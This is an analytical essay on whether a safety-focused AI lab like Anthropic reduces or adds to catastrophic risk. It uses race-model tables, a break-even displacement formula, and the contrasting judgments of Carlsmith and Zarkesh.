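A safety-motivated lab is meant to behave differently from its competitors. *Racing to the Precipice* doesn't include such a team, but its model can be extended to one. Suppose a fourth team commits to a given level of precautions, and the other three, knowing this, each choose their best response. The results below assume that μ is 1, enmity is 0.5 and no team knows any team's ability, including its own.

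| Fourth team's precautions | Its rivals' precautions | Chance that the fourth team wins | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| No fourth team | 0.67 | – | 33% |
| 0.50, the same as its rivals | 0.50 | 25% | 50% |
| 0.68 | 0.58 | 16% | 40% |
| 0.83 | 0.63 | 10% | 35% |
| 1.00 | 0.67 | 5% | 32% |

A newcomer that takes slightly more precautions than any team took before it arrived still raises the risk from 33 to 40 percent, because its rivals respond by taking fewer. Its level of precaution has to reach about 0.89 before its entry lowers the risk. Even a perfectly safe newcomer lowers the risk by less than two percentage points, because it hardly ever wins. If an ordinary fourth team would otherwise enter, the risk would be 50 percent, so any of these careful newcomers would lower it.

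*Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (2023) reports a similar pattern for subsidies. Supporting a much more safety-conscious developer often improves safety, but supporting one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious can often do harm. A founder adding a lab to the race should therefore aim to make it far more careful than its rivals, which is difficult for a lab that also has to keep up with them.

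Distrust of rivals can raise the risk further. Anthropic's founders distrusted OpenAI's leaders, and a team that dreads a rival's success has high enmity in Armstrong's sense. If a fourth team's arrival raised enmity across the field from 0.5 to 0.75, the risk would rise from 33 percent with three teams to 67 percent with four. If enmity stayed at 0.5, the risk with four teams would be 50 percent.

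A lab's confidence in its own methods can have the same effect, as Tan (2025) showed in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, which models a race where the winner takes everything and a catastrophe harms both developers. Suppose launching costs a lab 10, the lab would lose 100 in a catastrophe, and it thinks its AI has a 60 percent chance of being safe. If it thinks the same of its rival's AI, it prefers to launch first once the prize is worth more than 16.7. If it puts its rival's chance at 55 percent, that threshold falls to 8.3, and if it would also lose 200 in a catastrophe instead of 100, the threshold falls to zero. In this model, the labs most afraid of a catastrophe launch soonest, provided they think their rivals' AI is less likely to be safe. Launching first may be the right decision if the lab is correct about its rival and the rival is about to launch, but if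 both labs believe they are the safer one, both rush.

A new lab usually starts behind. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), people played a simplified race, choosing between safe and unsafe development. Players who were behind chose the unsafe option more often than players who were ahead, and when both players in a pair had chosen it, they tended to keep choosing it. Players in a laboratory game risk far less than a company does, but the result suggests that a newcomer will find it hardest to stay cautious while it is catching up. It also suggests that an older lab may become less careful if a newcomer overtakes it.

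A careful newcomer can do more good if it changes how its rivals behave. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that a cautious public project can improve welfare in some environments. UChicago Harris describes this as a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed, offers a safer route to AGI and encourages private firms to be more cautious. A private firm can have some of the same effect if it credibly commits to going slowly, because its competitors should then slow down too.

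Anthropic's stated aims resemble that project's, but its funding differs. A government can fund a slow project for years, whereas Anthropic depends on customers and shareholders, so rivals have less reason to believe that it will hold back. Dario Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary would count as a commitment in this sense only if Anthropic stood to lose something by breaking it.

Anthropic hopes instead to influence its rivals through a "race to the top" on safety, and Gan's model gives some idea of how large that influence would have to be. If all three labs raised the share of computing power they spend on safety from 5 to 10 percent, the risk would fall from 75 to 67.5 percent. At 25 percent, it would fall to 53.6 percent, even though the labs would also spend more on capability research. That is about the same risk as with two labs spending 5 percent. So if the third lab had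 joined the race without replacing a competitor, it would have to persuade the whole industry to multiply its safety share by five to offset the risk it had added.

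## How far the verdict depends on the displacement fraction

Someone who knew the displacement fraction, *d*, exactly would still not know whether a safety-motivated lab does more good than harm. That also depends on three amounts of risk, measured here in percentage points of the chance of an AI catastrophe:

- *A* is the risk the new lab adds if it is simply one more competitor, given how careful it really is.
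- *B* is the risk avoided when the careful lab holds a place that a less careful one would otherwise hold.
- *I* is the risk the lab removes through things it does whether or not it displaces anyone, such as safety research and policy work.

### Building the calculation

If the existing developers pose a risk *R*, the risk becomes *R* + *A* − *I* when lab D, the careful newcomer, joins them. If lab E, its less careful substitute, joins instead, the risk becomes *R* + *A* + *B*, because E adds as much risk as D would by competing (*A*), plus the extra danger from its lower standards (*B*).

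If nobody founds D, E fills a fraction *d* of the place, and the risk is *R* + *d*(*A* + *B*). Founding D therefore changes the risk by

(*R* + *A* − *I*) − (*R* + *d*(*A* + *B*)) = (1 − *d*)*A* − *dB* − *I*

A negative result means that D makes the world safer. *R* drops out, although *A*, *B* and *I* would probably all be smaller if AI were less dangerous. Setting the change to zero gives the break-even point:

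*d*\* = (*A* − *I*) / (*A* + *B*)

This fraction is the net harm D does as an extra competitor divided by the harm E would do. If D would do half as much harm as E, founding D lowers the risk only if E was more likely than not to appear.

### Which disputes the numbers represent

The values in this table are illustrations, not estimates. The two columns after *d*\* give the change in risk in percentage points, the first if the lab only adds a developer to the race and the second if it fully replaces another developer.

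| *A* | *B* | *I* | *d*\* | Change at *d* = 0 | Change at *d* = 1 | Who might hold this view |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.50 | +1.5 | −1.5 | People who agree about the labs' conduct and disagree about whether E would have appeared |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 0.67 | +2 | −1 | A critic who thinks the lab's research and policy work achieves nothing |
| 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 | −3 | A defender who thinks that work makes up for all the harm of an extra competitor |
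| 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | +2 | 0 | A critic who thinks every lab behaves the same way under pressure |
| 2 | 1 | −1 | 1 | +3 | 0 | A critic who thinks the lab's reassurances or lobbying make the world less safe |

In the first row, the evidence on chips, money and staff could settle the argument. A critic who sets *d* at 0.2 expects the lab to add 0.9 points of risk, while a defender who sets it at 0.8 expects the lab to remove 0.9 points. In the third row, the lab's other work already cancels the harm of an extra competitor, so the same evidence affects only how much good the lab does, not whether founding it was a mistake.

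The fourth row is the worst for the replacement argument. If D and E would behave identically, even full replacement brings no gain, and a founder can claim at most that the lab did no harm.

In general, *d* can reverse the verdict only if *I* lies between −*B* and *A*. Within that range, how much a change in *d* affects the risk depends on *A* + *B*. With the values in the first row, raising *d* by 0.1 lowers the risk by 0.3 points. If *A* and *B* were both a tenth as large, the same increase would lower the risk by only 0.03 points.

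### Estimates of the terms

Nobody appears to have published an estimate of *A*, *B* or *I* for a real lab. The nearest substitutes are an economic model and a few guesses on discussion forums.

In Gan's scenario, the risk is 53 percent with two racing labs and 75 percent with three, so if lab E is the third racer, *A* + *B* is 22 percentage points. *A*'s share of this depends on how far a careful third lab holds back while its rivals race. The table combines Gan's results for three levels of restraint with the break-even formula, and sets *I* at zero.

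| Computing power the third lab spends on capability research | Risk of catastrophe | *A* | *B* | *d*\* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 68% | 15 | 7 | 0.68 |
| 5% | 65% | 12 | 10 | 0.55 |
| 0.06% | 57% | 4 | 18 | 0.18 |

The less capability research the lab does, the less its founders need to rely on it replacing another developer. But a lab that uses only 0.06 percent of its computing power for capability research will not stay at the frontier for long, and most founders of careful labs want to stay there. A lab that keeps pace with its rivals has a break-even displacement fraction near 1. Gan describes the inputs as a scenario, so the table is a guide to the direction of these effects, not their size.

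In a forum discussion of how the leading labs compare, one user guessed that Anthropic does 75 units of harm per dollar if an average AI company does 100. The user thought that Anthropic made things worse by adding competition, but that a superintelligence under its control would be a little less likely to kill everyone. If the average company stands in for lab E and both labs spend the same amount, *d*\* is 0.75.

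The same user saw a significant chance, though below 50%, that Anthropic was the worst company, because its reputation for caution might create a false sense of security and keep good regulations from passing. In that case *d*\* would be above 1, and no amount of replacement could justify the lab. Another participant believed Anthropic did more damage than OpenAI by drawing people who worry about extinction into frontier work. That participant was uncertain by orders of magnitude about how much damage each did.

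A different forum user put the chance that Anthropic directly causes an existential catastrophe at 2 to 5 percent. This is not an estimate of *A*, because it leaves out the pressure Anthropic puts on its rivals and includes catastrophes that another lab would have caused soon afterwards anyway.

Other guesses are in months instead of risk. Writing about Anthropic's release of Claude 3 in 2024, one forum poster thought that what OpenAI could learn from the model might bring powerful AI forward by three months at worst. Converting months into risk requires knowing how much risk a lost month adds. In Gan's scenario, slowing all three labs enough to lengthen the final, dangerous period by one month lowers the risk by about 2 percentage points if racing carries a 75 percent risk, and by about 1.3 points if it carries 25 percent. Months lost in 2024, long before any such period, presumably add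 less risk.

### A replacement that arrives late

If every month counts equally, a new company that took 21 months to reach the frontier, as xAI did, could fill at most 65 percent of the place over five years. If most of the danger lies in the later years, a late replacement comes much closer to a full one. For example, if only 5 percent of the risk arises before E arrives, and E then fills the whole place, *d* in the formula should be 0.95.

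The difference can be even larger. In Gan's scenario, the dangerous period lasts 18 months at full speed, and three quarters of the accumulated danger falls in the last three months. Under the model's equations, the first twelve months contain only about 11 percent of it. A replacement that arrived a year into the period would be present for a third of the time but 89 percent of the danger. With *A* at 2, *B* at 1 and *I* at 0.5, using 0.89 instead of 0.33 for *d* changes the verdict from 0.5 points of added risk to 1.2 points of avoided risk.

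This helps the defenders of a lab founded in 2021, when there were few possible substitutes. They now only have to show that another developer would have been in place before the danger was greatest, even if none was ready in 2021.

But some early harm lasts. If D speeds up the field during its first two years, E's later arrival does not undo that. Suppose that a quarter of *A*, or 0.5 points, comes from this early speedup, and that E would have caused none of it. With *d* at 0.95 for everything else, founding D lowers the risk by about 0.9 points instead of 1.35. The weight on each period should therefore reflect when the lab's presence changes the outcome, which may be years before the catastrophe it makes more likely.

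To count toward *d*, a late arrival must also be a lab that would enter only if D were absent. If E would enter in 2028 whether or not D exists, D has not replaced it. Amazon may be an example, since it released its own capable model while still backing Anthropic. As the market grows, it becomes easier to mistake labs that would have entered anyway for substitutes.

Finally, if most of the danger comes late, *B* depends much more on how careful the lab is then than on its founders' intentions. *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (Zarkesh, 2026) describes how such intentions changed at Anthropic, where Zarkesh worked from October 2024 until the summer of 2026. At first the company was unsure whether to do capability research. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding it up, and eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. It also dropped a commitment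 to pause unilaterally under certain conditions.

Zarkesh also credits Anthropic with recent sacrifices that its rivals had not matched, such as delaying its next frontier training run and moving a substantial number of capability researchers to safety work. So the lab's conduct can improve or worsen, and a value of *B* based on 2021 may be badly wrong by the time most of the risk arrives.

### Who would have filled the place

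The formula multiplies *d* by *B*, which is valid only if the chance of a replacement is independent of how careful that replacement would be. The two are probably linked, because few people could have started another frontier lab in 2021, and many of them shared the fears of Anthropic's founders.

Suppose that, without D, there is a 30 percent chance that an equally careful lab appears, a 20 percent chance that a careless one does, and a 50 percent chance that no lab does. Replacing the careless lab would avoid 3 points of risk, and replacing the careful one would avoid none, so *dB* is 0.2 × 3, or 0.6. A defender who instead multiplies the 50 percent chance that either lab appears by the 3 points for the careless lab gets 1.5, two and a half times the correct value. With *A* at 2 and *I* at 0.5, this mistake raises the calculated gain from 0.1 points to 1 point.

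The same error can also occur in the opposite direction. If only reckless companies have enough money to enter late, the most likely substitute is worse than the average AI company, and a calculation based on the average underestimates what D prevents. Anyone who gives a value for *d* should therefore say which developers they have in mind.

Without D, sometimes no other new lab appears, and existing rivals take on part of the chips and staff D would have had. The pressure from an additional competitor is then absent, but less careful developers still do some of the same work. This case needs separate values of *d* for *A* and *B*. If all of *A* comes from that pressure, *d* is 0 for *A* but might be 0.5 for *B*. With the values from the first row of the table, founding D then adds 1 point of risk, whereas using 0.5 for both terms would show no change.

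Karnofsky told 80,000 Hours that he predicted only a slight slowdown. This prediction is hard to place in the formula for a related reason. To the extent that speed makes AI dangerous, the prediction is about the product (1 − *d*)*A* and does not separate the two factors. A net addition of 0.2 points could mean that *A* is 2 and *d* is 0.9, or that *A* is 0.4 and *d* is 0.5. With *B* at 1 and *I* at 0, the lab removes 0.7 points of risk in the first case and 0.3 in the second.

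People who use the replacement argument should apply it to *I* as well. If the investment and chips would have gone to another lab, some of the safety research might have too. Suppose a lab's research and policy work removes 2 points of risk, but the same people would have removed 1 point working elsewhere. Only the 1-point difference counts as *I*. With *A* at 2 and *B* at 1, the break-even point rises from 0 to 0.33, so the verdict again depends on replacement.

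Even a well-known example of Anthropic's influence has this problem. Anthropic's responsible scaling policy is a set of rules tying the lab's precautions to what its models can do. The post on Claude 3 expresses doubt that OpenAI would have written its own version if Anthropic had not existed. But it adds that the idea seems to have started with the outside evaluators now called METR, so OpenAI might have picked it up from them.

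Beliefs about the terms can also change the terms. Zarkesh argues that Anthropic justifies pushing the frontier largely by its distrust of the other labs, which gives it an incentive to keep thinking badly of them, because a more charitable view of OpenAI would make Anthropic's speed harder to defend. If Zarkesh is right, people inside a safety-motivated lab will tend to overestimate *B*.

That distrust may raise *A* too, because labs that expect the worst of each other find it harder to agree on a slower pace. Zarkesh's example is OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text and can show outsiders how fast a lab is advancing. Labs guard these figures, and OpenAI released them with no assurance that others would too. Zarkesh calls this an olive branch and worries that Anthropic will struggle to trust it. Zarkesh also concedes that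 OpenAI may expect a limit based on perplexity to help it compete, so the release is weak evidence about how careful OpenAI is.

### Two verdicts that rest on what the lab does

In November 2025, when Joe Carlsmith explained his decision to join Anthropic, he judged that the company was probably good for the world on balance. His reasoning rests mainly on *I*. He thought that frontier companies can do some valuable things better than anyone else, and that Anthropic was unusually likely to do them. His list includes:

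- studying alignment on the most capable models and publishing the results;
- showing the public worrying behaviour in those models;
- setting an example of good practice for the industry;
- pressing for the right regulations and pauses;
- switching to large amounts of automated safety research when the time comes.

Carlsmith weighed these against what he called Anthropic's "marginal role" in intensifying the race, shortening timelines and contributing to risky development, and thought the good outweighed the harm. It is not clear whether "marginal" already excludes harm that others would have done anyway. If it doesn't, he believes that *I* is greater than *A*, and his verdict holds even if *d* is 0. If it does, he is comparing *I* with (1 − *d*)*A*, and a low enough *d* could reverse his verdict.

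Carlsmith wrote that the only viable justifications for trying to build superintelligence appeal to the possibility that somebody else will build it anyway. He relies here on the first premise of the replacement argument, not the disputed one about who would hold Anthropic's place. He also thought that no company, including Anthropic, had an adequate plan for building superintelligence safely, and that a wiser world would not let any of them try.

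Carlsmith's case is weakest for valuable actions that would badly hurt Anthropic's business. He was wary of arguments that depend on Anthropic taking such actions, and wished he were more confident that it would leave the race if that became the right choice, since leaving could destroy the company. If most of *I* comes from actions on his list that do the business little harm, such as publishing research, it may be fairly secure but small. It could be large if it comes mainly from what Anthropic would do in a crisis, but nobody can check that in advance.

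Carlsmith said he was less sure of his conclusion than he would like. He planned to accept shares in Anthropic for the time being, though he acknowledged the conflict of interest. He did not treat the verdict on the company as decisive for his own choice, because he thought a person can do good work at an organisation that does harm overall.

A year later, Zarkesh accepted much of the same list but reached the opposite verdict, finding Anthropic's net impact hard to justify. In the letter, Zarkesh praises Anthropic's alignment research, its work with politicians, the precedents it set for safety and transparency, and its efforts to make people aware of the risks. But Zarkesh also believes that Anthropic pushed the frontier forward, sped up Chinese developers through distillation, and pressed OpenAI and Google to concentrate on AI that improves itself. Zarkesh gives even more weight to Anthropic's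 hostile view of its competitors and of China, blaming it for hampering cooperation between labs and between countries.

Like the lab's benefits, those harms might have happened without it. Chinese developers could have distilled OpenAI's models instead, for example, and Google would have pressed OpenAI in any case. The damage to cooperation may be the harm least likely to have happened anyway, since it comes from views that a different lab might not have held. It could be counted as a negative part of *I*, and then even full replacement would not remove it.

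Carlsmith and Zarkesh could agree on *d* and still disagree about Anthropic. Suppose both put *d* at 0.3, *A* at 2 and *B* at 1. If Carlsmith put *I* at 2.5, he would conclude that the lab removes 1.4 points of risk, while Zarkesh, with *I* at 0.5, would conclude that it adds 0.6. With these numbers, better evidence about where Anthropic's chips would have gone could not change Carlsmith's verdict, which would stay favourable even at a *d* of 0. To change his mind, a critic would have to show that rivals would have adopted the same safety practices without Anthropic, or that Anthropic's research does less to prevent a catastrophe than he thinks.

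Zarkesh also argues in the letter that Anthropic is now in an extraordinary position to influence how AI develops, and that the case for its existence no longer needs to rest on a low opinion of its competitors. Such a case would depend on *I*, as Carlsmith's does, and on whether Anthropic will support limits that would make it lose its lead.
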